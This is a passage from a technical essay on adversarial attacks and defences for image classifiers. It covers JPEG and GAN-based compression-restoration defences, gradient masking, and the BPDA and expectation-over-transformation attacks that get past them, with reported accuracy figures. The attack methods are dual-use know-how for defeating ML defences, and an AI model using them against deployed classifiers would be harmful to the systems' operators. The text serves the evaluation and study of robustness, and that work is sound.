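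These theorems concern average error and don't directly address attacks, but they do show that realism alone is a poor test of a restorer. Blau and Michaeli point out that a system that ignored its input and returned random natural photographs would have perfect realism. Such a system would be useless as a defence, even though no perturbation could affect it.

A restorer that does use its input can become sensitive to small changes in it. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, study this through the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which a restorer can magnify a difference between two inputs. They prove that, for a deterministic restorer:

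K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

W is the distance between two distributions of image pairs: originals with their degraded versions, and restored images with the same degraded versions. It is small only when the restored images both look natural and fit the degraded ones. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the images and the type of degradation. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit. Many different originals could have produced nearly the same degraded image, and a realistic restorer has to reproduce that variety. A deterministic restorer can do this only by giving very different outputs for very similar inputs.

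Ohayon and colleagues showed the effect on 1,000 photographs of faces, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels with added noise. They altered each small image by up to 16/255 per value so that GFPGAN, a restorer that produces realistic faces, would output a face that a classifier labelled "female". The share of restored faces labelled "female" by a second classifier, which was not used in the attack, rose from 63.3% to 72.2%, and some faces gained make-up or jewellery. With a restorer trained only to minimise pixel error, which gave blurrier faces, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The second classifier's results suggest that the realistic restorer probably changed what the faces showed, rather than only exploiting a weakness in the first classifier.

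The attackers in this experiment altered the degraded image directly. In a compression-restoration defence, an attacker must alter the picture before compression, so rounding limits the inputs that can reach the restorer. Räber and colleagues also expect realism to help the defender, because invented detail can obscure adversarial noise and keep the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. They tested this by attacking codecs with adjustable realism.

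A restorer can avoid the limit on deterministic restorers by sampling at random from all the originals consistent with the degraded image. Its output can then be both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with that image, but which details appear depends on chance. Even without an attacker, it would still restore 42% of the wolves and huskies as the wrong animal.

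## How does an attacker get past a known preprocessing step?

An attacker who knows about a preprocessing step would normally treat it as part of the model and run PGD on the complete system f(g(x)). This fails with JPEG because of rounding. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 37 with a step size of 16 becomes 32, and so do 36.9 and 37.1. Tiny changes to the input leave the output unchanged, so the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist.

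The chain rule carries this zero back to the pixels. Write u = g(x) for the preprocessed image, and J_g(x) for the table of rates at which each value in u changes with each value in x. Then:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y)

Rounding inside g makes every entry in J_g(x) zero, so the whole gradient is zero. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes. A tester who ran only this attack would record perfect robustness, although adversarial examples still exist.

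Gradient masking can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that limited numerical precision made their gradients exactly zero. A modified loss function fixed the problem.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner trace masking to three design features. Some defences contain operations without a usable derivative, such as rounding. Others behave randomly, so a gradient computed on one run is unreliable for the next. Still others pass the image through so many computational steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on masking. Their attacks bypassed six of these completely and one partially.

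### Using a stand-in for the gradient

Their remedy for rounding is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step, the attacker runs the image through the real g and the real f to find out what the classifier receives. To compute the gradient, the attacker then replaces J_g with the corresponding table for a smooth stand-in s:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

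The simplest stand-in is the identity, s(x) = x, which makes J_s the identity matrix. The estimate is then the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image. Against JPEG, the attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient on the compressed copy, uses it to update the uncompressed image, and repeats.

The attacker has to keep the real preprocessing step g in the forward pass. If they used the identity in both the forward and backward passes, they would be attacking the model as if it had no defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and, against another, many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass.

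The identity works well when g(x) is close to x, as it is for mild compression or denoising. Rounding is flat between jumps, but if coefficients are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, raising the input by 4 raises the output by 4 on average, as it would under the identity. The approximation is worse for fine patterns under strong compression, because their coefficients cluster near zero and most small changes are rounded away. The identity then overestimates the attacker's influence on the output.

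An attacker can then train a network to imitate g and compute J_s from that network, as Räber and colleagues did. Such a network can also help when g has a true gradient, as they found for one neural codec at 16/255.

### Making JPEG differentiable

Another option is to rewrite JPEG so that it has useful derivatives throughout. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, noted that every step except rounding is already easy to differentiate. They replaced rounding with:

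round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The cubic term is never larger than 0.125, so the result stays close to true rounding. Its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two. For the coefficient of 37, which becomes 2.31 after division by 16, the slope is about 0.29. For a coefficient of 39.5, just below the boundary at 40, it is about 0.66. The attacker's gradient is therefore weighted towards coefficients that a small change could move into the next step.

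Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used the differentiable version to compute the perturbations and real JPEG to test them. With ten steps and a budget of 3/255, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Gradients taken from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The classifier alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
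| The classifier behind JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

An attack on quality 50 reduced accuracy to 0.6% at that setting but did no better than the unaware attack at quality 25. Keeping the quality factor secret might therefore help against an attack on a single setting. An attacker who doesn't know the quality factor can target several at once, as in the last row. Shin and Song combined the gradients for no compression and three quality factors, giving more weight to the versions that the current image fooled least. The resulting images worked at every setting tested.

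The difference was larger when the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label out of 1,000. At 7/255 and quality 25, the unaware attack succeeded on 0.1% of images and the combined attack on 69.1%.

*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) improved the approximation. Its output matches real JPEG more closely than that of the best earlier version, by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 at strong compression, or about 2.2 and 9 times less squared error. Attackers therefore have good gradients even at the low quality factors where the identity is a poor approximation.

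### Averaging over random choices

Some defences draw a random transformation t for each image. The attacker cannot know the draw in advance and instead looks for a perturbation that works on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ Eₜ[L(f(t(x)), y)] = Eₜ[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The attacker samples n transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each, and averages the gradients. Ten samples per step were enough to defeat one defence that randomly switched off parts of the classifier.

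Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each image by a random amount and placing it at a random position within a border. The strongest attack they tested, which used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

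Athalye and colleagues needed both backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack Guo's transformations. The two that had worked best as defences, total variation minimisation and image quilting, resemble later compression-restoration defences because they discard parts of the image and rebuild it. Total variation minimisation drops pixels at random and fills in a smooth picture from the rest. Image quilting reassembles the picture from small patches of clean images. Both are random and have no usable derivative, so Athalye and colleagues averaged BPDA gradients over random draws. They attacked cropping and rescaling with EOT alone, and JPEG and bit-depth reduction with BPDA, using the identity function for the backward pass.

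The strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% against unaware attackers, but attackers who knew about them reduced it to 0% and made the model give every image the wrong label they had chosen. Athalye and colleagues give the perturbation budget as a normalised L2 distance of 0.01 in their text and 0.005 in their summary of results, but either would be small in Guo's experiments. They add that quilting may hold up better if the attacker lacks full knowledge of how it works.

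### Projecting an image onto a generator's outputs

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN repair images with a generative model, as later restorers do. PixelDefend searches within a small distance of the input for a more probable image. It estimates probability with a model of clean images that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The PixelDefend paper reports 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It describes an attack on the whole system as impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation. BPDA avoids that computation on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than the classifier had alone.

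*Defense-GAN* replaces the input with the closest image that its generator G can produce, which it finds by adjusting the generator's input z with gradient descent. In the main experiments, Samangouei and colleagues took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, because a single search can get stuck at a poor match. With too many steps, the search begins to reproduce the perturbation as well as the picture.

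Samangouei and colleagues argued that the 200-step search would protect the system, since an attacker would have to send gradients back through every step. On MNIST, the defence raised one classifier's accuracy under the C&W attack from 14.1% to 98.9%. Athalye and colleagues read such figures as a warning, because the attack had no limit on perturbation size and should always have succeeded, yet it caused errors on at most 30% of images.

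They avoided the search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. The attacker adjusts z directly, to minimise:

‖G(z) − x‖² − c · L(f(G(z)), y)

The first term keeps the generated image close to x, the second rewards a wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. Every attack found an adversarial example, with an average L2 distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would return each of these images unchanged, because the generator can produce it.

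In practice, *Defense-GAN* does not project images perfectly. Its search often ended at a slightly different image, which undid the attack and gave the defence some protection that its theory did not predict. BPDA reduced accuracy only to 55%, at a distortion of 0.0051. A later revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) got past this protection with an attack that searches for pairs of adversarial images among the generator's outputs. According to *MAD-VAE* (2020), this attack reduced *Defense-GAN*'s accuracy to 3%.

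Most later restorers replace the search with a single pass through a trained network. This saves the defender much computation, but it also means the attacker has fewer steps to backpropagate through. To attack r(c(x)), an attacker can differentiate through such a restorer r directly and needs a differentiable stand-in only for the compressor c.

### Does stronger compression resist BPDA?

Liu and colleagues tested *Feature Distillation*, their modified JPEG, against 100 steps of BPDA on Inception v3. They also tested standard JPEG at three quality factors.

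| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| *Feature Distillation*, original step sizes | 77% | 10% |
| *Feature Distillation*, doubled | 76% | 42% |
| *Feature Distillation*, tripled | 74% | 60% |

Lowering the JPEG quality from 75 to 10 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45%, but clean accuracy fell to 61%, 17 points below the undefended classifier. With tripled quantization steps, *Feature Distillation* matched the clean accuracy of JPEG at quality 75 and kept 60% accuracy under attack. JPEG loses more clean accuracy because a lower quality factor also enlarges the quantization steps for fine detail.

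The figures for strong compression probably overstate its robustness. Liu and colleagues ran the released BPDA code, which approximates JPEG's gradient with the identity, and this approximation becomes less accurate as the quantisation steps grow. Shin and Song used a differentiable JPEG at quality 25 and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.9% with ten attack iterations and a perturbation budget of 1/255. The two results are only loosely comparable because the classifiers differ and Liu and colleagues list their accuracies without a budget. Attacking *Feature Distillation* through a differentiable version of its own rounding would show how much of the 60% accuracy remains.

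### Signs of a weak evaluation

Since an attack can fail because of its own faults, Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspect masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps, which suggests that the longer attacks are getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. It could always turn the picture into something else entirely.
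- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

One defence recoded each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy in its developers' white-box test but only 67% against adversarial examples made on another model. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

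Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works, and its measured accuracy also depends on how the tester combines results from different attacks. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correctly classified only if no attack succeeds on it.

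Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences in 2017 were tested against attacks designed for them, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of their 2020 study. They still weakened all thirteen defences they chose with existing techniques, and most turned out no more robust than an undefended model. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

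The successful attacks were also simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the complete system, including any preprocessing, and adding complications only when simple gradient descent fails. They warn against loss functions that can reach their best value without the model misclassifying the input. If the gradients remain poor, the tester should try attacks that use only the model's scores or labels. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so they conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

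Recent reviews suggest that tests of defences are still flawed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists masked gradients, badly chosen attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks among the common faults. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that no single procedure detects gradient masking in every kind of system, and cites incorrect gradients in tests of diffusion-based purification as a newer source of error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke twelve defences for language models, considers testing in that field worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and a family of methods with mathematical guarantees as the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but considers neither satisfactory in practice.

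### When the purifier moves second

Preprocessing works much better when the perturbation is fixed before the preprocessing is chosen. Some people add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, to stop image generators from editing the pictures or learning to imitate them. Anyone who wants to misuse a picture can then try several filters and keep the best result. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that here the person preprocessing the picture is the attacker, and that JPEG and diffusion models often remove the protection. Their own method blurs the perturbation to make its frequencies look more natural. On one measure, it kept up to 93% of its effect after all the removal methods tested, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four methods meant to stop a generator from learning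 a person's face, and all four failed after simple filtering or diffusion-based purification. *MetaCloak-JPEG* computes its perturbation through JPEG to withstand compression, replacing rounding with the identity on the backward pass, but someone removing the perturbation can still choose a different filter. JPEG's success against published, fixed perturbations is therefore poor evidence that it can protect a classifier, whose attackers can study the defence before they choose a perturbation.

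## How does repeated JPEG compression and restoration work, and does it hold?

An attacker can get past rounding with BPDA and past random choices with EOT. Ferrari and colleagues accepted that each obstacle fails alone, but expected the two together to be harder to overcome. Their defence, *(Compress and Restore)N*, compresses an image with JPEG at a random quality factor, restores it with a GAN, and repeats the process N times, without changing the classifier.

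### The algorithm

In the main tests N is 3, and the defence handles each image as follows:

1. Draw a quality factor at random between 20 and 60.
2. Compress the image with JPEG at that quality factor.
3. Restore the image with one of three GANs, which specialise in quality factors of 20, 40 and 60. Use the GAN closest to the quality factor just drawn.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 twice, with a new quality factor each time.
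5. Pass the result to the classifier.

Let J(x, q) be the image after JPEG compression at quality q, and let r(x, q) be the output of the GAN closest to q. Each round computes:

xₖ = r(J(xₖ₋₁, qₖ), qₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3

x₀ is the input image, and the classifier labels x₃. If the draws are 27, 52 and 41, the image passes through the GANs for quality 20, 60 and 40, in that order.

The defence uses several GANs because JPEG leaves different artefacts at different quality factors, and each GAN works best at the quality factor it was trained on. Ferrari and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable when each generator computed only a correction to the compressed image instead of the whole image.

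The training images came from DIV2K, a collection of photographs for research on image enlargement. Each GAN trained for 20 passes on random 256 × 256 pixel patches, which were randomly flipped and rotated. The training used neither adversarial examples nor the classifier.

### What each part contributes

Ferrari and colleagues tested simpler versions of the defence to find out which parts mattered, using 200 images and a ResNet-50 classifier. Their BPDA attack took up to 200 steps of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. To compute gradients, it replaced JPEG with the identity function and used the true gradients of the GANs.

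JPEG alone failed at every quality factor that left clean accuracy intact, and compressing three times at quality 40 was no better than compressing once. In the earlier rounding example, with a step size of 16, the first compression changes a coefficient of 37 to 32, and the second leaves it there because 32 is already a multiple of 16. Apart from small errors in the conversion to pixels and back, repeating the compression at a fixed quality changes nothing, so the identity remains a good approximation of the whole chain. A random quality factor, which changes the step sizes between rounds, raised accuracy under attack, but not enough to make JPEG a usable defence without a restorer.

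Adding a GAN at a fixed quality factor gave mixed results. At quality 5 or 10, restoration improved accuracy against large perturbations, but the classifier still made mistakes on clean images. At higher quality factors, the classifier labelled almost all clean images correctly, but the attack succeeded quickly. Three rounds of compression and restoration at quality 40 gave about 25% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, slightly better than one round.

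The full defence, with random quality factors and changing GANs, reached 80.3% at 8/255 and 59.4% at 16/255, so random selection accounts for most of the measured robustness. Ferrari and colleagues credit the changing GANs in particular, but their test varied the quality factor and the GAN together. They explain that they could not vary the quality factor alone because each GAN fits only one setting. A narrower range would have nearly separated the two effects. The GAN for quality factor 40 is the closest match for every factor from 31 to 49, so a tester could vary the quality factor within that range and keep the same GAN.

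### Results on 1,000 images

The main tests used 1,000 images that the undefended classifier labels correctly. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on images that have been through three rounds of compression and restoration.

| Quality factor | Attack | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | BPDA with EOT, ten draws per step | 31.7% | 8.9% |
| Random | BPDA, one draw per step | 86.5% | 60.1% |
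| Random | BPDA, with the identity replacing both JPEG and the GANs | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| Random | BPDA with EOT, ten draws per step | 91.4% | 77.7% |

The defence in the first row has no randomness, so all ten draws are identical and the attack is effectively ordinary BPDA. Random selection raised accuracy at 8/255 by about 55 percentage points, even against the most effective of the three attacks on it. Results were similar for two other classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet. For comparison, Ferrari and colleagues cite the 60% that Liu and colleagues reported for *Feature Distillation*.

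They also ran four other attacks. C&W and DeepFool use gradients, while Nattack and Square Attack need only the scores that the defended system returns. Nattack tests 100 samples in each of up to 300 iterations to find a distribution of perturbations that often succeed. Square Attack adds square-shaped changes at random positions and keeps those that help, across 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Perturbation size | No defence | JPEG, quality 40 | Full defence |
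|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | L2 of 0.005 (normalised) | 16.4% | 52.2% | 97.4% |
| C&W | L2 of 0.01 (normalised) | 7.1% | 33.9% | 96.2% |
| DeepFool | No set budget | 0.0% | 12.2% | 88.8% |
| Nattack | 8/255 | 0.0% | not tested | 97.2% |
| Nattack | 16/255 | 0.0% | not tested | 95.8% |
| Square Attack | L2 of 5 (not normalised) | 0.7% | 5.9% | 98.3% |
| Square Attack | L2 of 10 (not normalised) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

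These figures look better than the BPDA results, but random selection may have disrupted the attacks. Square Attack keeps a change if it appears to lower the score for the correct label. Because the defence draws new quality factors for every query, the score can fall because of the draw alone, and the attack then keeps a useless change. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the scores, though this would take more queries.

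DeepFool's result is one of the warning signs of masked gradients, since an attack with no limit on perturbation size should eventually succeed on every image. But masked gradients may not be the cause. DeepFool stops once the label changes, which leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, and a new random draw may move it back. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, also found C&W and DeepFool easier to resist than PGD, and suggested that the small perturbations these two attacks produce might be the reason. In the defence's favour, BPDA did more damage than either score-based attack, as it should if its gradients are informative.

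### Why did averaging weaken the attack?

Averaging over random draws (EOT) made the attack weaker than plain BPDA. With all three classifiers, accuracy at 16/255 was 17 to 21 percentage points higher under EOT, although EOT used ten times as many gradients. This is unexpected, because averaging should help an attacker by giving a steadier estimate of the direction to move in.

Ferrari and colleagues regard this as evidence for their design. They concede that a random quality factor would not stop EOT by itself, because JPEG is deterministic once the quality factor is known. But they argue that changing the GAN makes the attack harder, because each set of GAN parameters defines its own distribution of images and EOT must estimate an average over several distributions at once. A successful adversarial example must also work on all of these distributions, so it has to lie where their manifolds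 intersect. Such examples should be rare and need large distortions, and the perturbations in the paper's sample images are indeed easy to see.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. If few perturbations work against every combination of GANs, the defence is robust however good the attacker's gradients are. But the formula behind EOT also holds for a mixture of distributions, and three GANs over three rounds give a mixture of only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences.

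If every quality factor between 20 and 60 is equally likely, the GAN for quality 40 handles half of the rounds and the other two handle a quarter each. The sequence 40, 40, 40 has a one in eight chance of being drawn, while each sequence that doesn't use the quality-40 GAN has a one in 64 chance. Ten random draws include about eight different sequences on average, so any one step of the attack misses most of the 27 possible sequences.

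An attacker could cover all 27 GAN sequences with little more work. Restoring every image with each of the three GANs in each round gives three images after the first round, nine after the second and 27 after the third. This takes 39 restorations in total, compared with 30 for ten separate draws. The classifier would have to process 27 images instead of ten, and the attacker would weight each gradient by the probability of its sequence. The exact quality factor would still vary within each sequence, but new draws at every attack step would gradually cover that variation too.

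This calculation shows only that computing the average is feasible, not that one small perturbation can defeat all 27 sequences. The GANs' shared architecture and training set suggests that one might, since adversarial examples often transfer between similar models. Ferrari and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that an ensemble is not much stronger than its strongest member. The one fixed sequence they tested on 1,000 images, with quality 40 in every round, kept 31.7% accuracy at 8/255. For the random version to reach 86.5% without breaking that pattern, another sequence would have to be far more robust than this one. Attacking each sequence separately would show whether any is.

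#### How many draws are enough?

Ten draws is at the low end of common practice, which *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts at about 10 to 30. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 draws when they attacked a defence that hides random parts of an image and reconstructs it. The number needed depends on the defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which sends each image along a random path through the classifier, reports no significant gain beyond ten. For the randomised defence in *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the draws from ten to 20 lowered accuracy by 6.34 percentage points at 8/255, but only 1.06 at 1/255.

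Too few draws would explain why an EOT attack is weak, but not why it is weaker than BPDA with a single draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that EOT optimises against the average of all draws while the test uses only one, so it behaves like an attack made on a different model. In experiments on diffusion-based defences, the averaged gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for a single draw, and gradients for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08. But plain BPDA has the same problem, since the draws it attacks also differ from the one in the test.

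The stopping rule may have contributed. Ferrari and colleagues ran their white-box attacks until they reached the perturbation budget. With steps of 0.001, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction changes by 8/255 after just over 30 steps. Steadier gradients produce more consistent movement, so an averaged attack could reach the limit and stop sooner. Standard PGD would keep adjusting the image within the limit.

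The way a test counts successes can also affect the ranking. *Stochastic Security* warns that a random defence may mislabel an image by chance even when its average prediction is correct. An attack that checks one draw at every step has many chances to count such an error as a success. The paper's remedy is to average the defended classifier's predictions over enough draws before deciding whether an attack has worked. This would show whether plain BPDA was the stronger attack or only appeared so by chance.

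#### How far can a weak attack mislead?

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) offers a warning from a similar kind of defence, which applies a random series of blurs, crops, colour changes and other transformations to copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions. The researchers tuned one such defence to be as robust as possible, then attacked it on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

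| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with EOT | 85.46% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% |
| EOT with a different loss function and optimiser | 6.34% |

All the attackers knew the defence and had exact gradients. The improvement came from a loss function borrowed from attacks on unseen models and an optimiser that handles noisy gradients better. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same changes lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%, so ordinary EOT does not always overestimate robustness this much. Still, a defence can have 70% accuracy under EOT and almost no robustness.

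Sitawarin and colleagues also found that poor approximations can weaken BPDA. When they attacked an earlier defence of the same type using networks trained to imitate its transformations, the defence kept 52.32% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 36.49% when the attack approximated every transformation with the identity, and to 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. Some of the trained networks could not reproduce operations such as cropping, which moves pixels a long way. One bad approximation in a chain of transformations can ruin the gradient for the whole chain.

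The attack on *(Compress and Restore)N* used the identity as the stand-in for each of the three JPEG compressions, but better stand-ins exist. When Räber and colleagues attacked a single round of JPEG at 8/255, accuracy fell to 10.01% with the identity and to 0.24% with a network trained to imitate JPEG. The gap could be wider over three rounds with quality factors as low as 20, where JPEG's output differs more from its input. The differentiable JPEG that Reich and colleagues published in 2024 would be another natural choice.

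### Repeated JPEG without a restorer

In 2025, repeating JPEG compression seemed to strengthen the defence, but something close to a retraction followed within months. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber and colleagues compressed Imagenette pictures repeatedly at quality 25 and attacked using gradients through every round. With perturbations of up to 8/255, ResNet-50's accuracy was about 21% after one round of compression and more than 90% after five. Accuracy on unattacked images barely changed, even after 50 rounds. Repetition also helped two neural codecs, which compress images with trained networks, raising accuracy under attack to about 40% after seven rounds.

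In *Keep It Real*, the same group (Räber and colleagues) reexamined the claim, this time letting the attacker compute gradients through a different number of rounds than the defence used. They tested JPEG without a restorer on ImageNet images, against PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
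| 50 | 50 | 67.92% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% | 69.92% |
| 10 | 1 | 7.02% | 69.94% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% | 71.54% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.94% | 80.64% |

Against 50 rounds of JPEG, an attacker who differentiated through the whole defence barely reduced accuracy, while one who differentiated through a single round reduced it to 7.10%. Accuracy depended on the number of rounds in the attack and hardly at all on the number in the defence. The clearest sign of gradient masking is in the last row, where perturbations computed through 25 rounds of JPEG had almost no effect even on an undefended classifier. The gradients used to compute them must have been nearly useless.

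Shin and Song's approximation of rounding, which Räber and colleagues used to compute JPEG's gradients, suggests how this happens. For a coefficient of 37 and a step size of 16, its slope is 0.29 in the first round. The output then lies so close to a multiple of 16 that the slope falls to about 0.003 in the second round and almost to zero in the third. The chain rule multiplies these slopes. The product shrinks more slowly for a coefficient of 39.5, which starts nearer to a rounding boundary. Its weight in the attacker's gradient is about twice that of the coefficient of 37 after one round and about 38,000 times as large after three.

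PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient evenly would not weaken the attack. When the gradient shrinks unevenly, a few coefficients determine the attack's direction and the rest have almost no influence. The gradient actually shrinks more gradually than this calculation implies, because converting the image to pixels between rounds shifts the coefficients slightly. Computing the gradient through only one round avoids the problem, and the result is still nearly correct for the whole chain because the later rounds hardly change the image.

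### Does the same weakness affect the version with GANs?

Both defences showed high accuracy when the attacker differentiated through every round, the same condition under which repeated JPEG seemed robust but was not. Räber and colleagues found a similar problem with a neural codec that reconstructs realistic detail. When they applied the codec repeatedly, the most effective attack on its best configuration again used fewer rounds than the defence. Repetition did give the codec modest gains against weaker attacks.

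Several differences prevent a direct inference. Ferrari and colleagues treated JPEG as the identity when computing gradients, giving it a slope of 1 everywhere, so rounding could not shrink them. They also used three rounds, not 50. With the quality factor fixed at 40, an attack using gradients through all three rounds and restorations still reduced accuracy to 31.7%, so repetition alone did not hide the gradients. Random quality factors and GANs also alter the image in every round, so a gradient through the first round may be less informative about the final output than it is for JPEG alone.

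Ferrari and colleagues tested an attack that replaces every JPEG and GAN step with the identity on the backward pass. Accuracy was 89.2% at 8/255, slightly higher than under the attack with the true GAN gradients, which is some evidence that those gradients were informative. But the replacement discards everything the attacker knows about the restorer, and the attack used no averaging. They did not report an attack through a single round, which would keep one GAN's gradient while avoiding the long chain.

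No one appears to have published an independent attack on the complete pipeline. *Keep It Real* cites the defence as an example of repeated compression, but its own attacks on repeated compression cover only JPEG and a neural codec. A convincing test would run PGD for several hundred steps within a fixed budget. It would use a close approximation of JPEG, the weighted average over all 27 GAN sequences, and gradients through one, two and three rounds. It would then classify each resulting image many times with new random draws, and count the attack as successful only if the average prediction was wrong.

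## What is lost by training the restorer only on clean images?

Ferrari and colleagues trained the GANs in *(Compress and Restore)N* on clean photographs alone, so that the defence would not depend on a particular attack. But clean-only training also has a blind spot. In its simplest form, it adjusts the restorer r to repair the output of the compressor c by minimising:

average of ‖r(c(x)) − x‖²

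Every x is a clean image, so this loss measures only how well r repairs compression damage. Suppose two restorers give identical outputs for every compressed image in the training set, but when an attacker adds a faint pattern that no training image contains, one removes it and the other triples its strength. Both have the same training loss, so the objective does not favour the safer one.

Adversarial training of the restorer would address this by minimising the classifier's loss under attack:

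average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(r(c(x + δ))), y) ]

It would also need a classifier f, correct labels y and a choice of attack, none of which clean-only training requires.

### A learned compressor and restorer

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) trained both its compressor and its restorer on clean images. The compressor reduces a colour image from the usual 24 bits per pixel (8 each for red, green and blue) to 12, and the restorer rebuilds a 24-bit image for the classifier.

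The compressor and the restorer each have nine convolutional layers, in which every output value depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the previous layer. The compressor expands the three colour channels to 256 over the first four layers, then narrows them to 12. The restorer expands those 12 channels to 256, then narrows them to three. Both networks preserve the image's width and height. Together they have about 1.6 million weights.

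The two halves train together on one loss:

average of ½‖r(c(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ‖c(x)‖²

The first term measures how closely the output matches the original, and the second favours codes with many zeros. λ sets the balance between them, and φ is Gaussian noise. The formula leaves out a sigmoid function, which comes after the noise and squeezes each of the 12 values to between 0 and 1.

ComDefend adds noise because it has to round each value to 0 or 1 to reach 12 bits per pixel. Without noise, the compressor learns to store information in intermediate values such as 0.3 and 0.7, and rounding then destroys the main structure of the picture. Noise makes these intermediate values unreliable. Jia and colleagues give its variance as 20, so a typical disturbance is about 4.5. A sigmoid input of 1, which would otherwise become 0.73, changes sign 41% of the time, but an input of 15, which becomes almost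 exactly 1, changes sign only about four times in 10,000. The compressor therefore learns to produce large positive or negative inputs to the sigmoid, because their outputs lose little when rounded.

Jia and colleagues trained the networks for 30 passes over the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10. They also used only clean images to choose among 40 combinations of λ and noise variance, keeping the one that gave a ResNet-50 classifier the highest accuracy, 91.82%. Removing the penalty gave 91.45%. One combination scored only 72.23%, although slightly more or less noise gave about 90%, so chance differences between training runs may be larger than the margin that decided the choice.

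### Resistance to noise and resistance to attack

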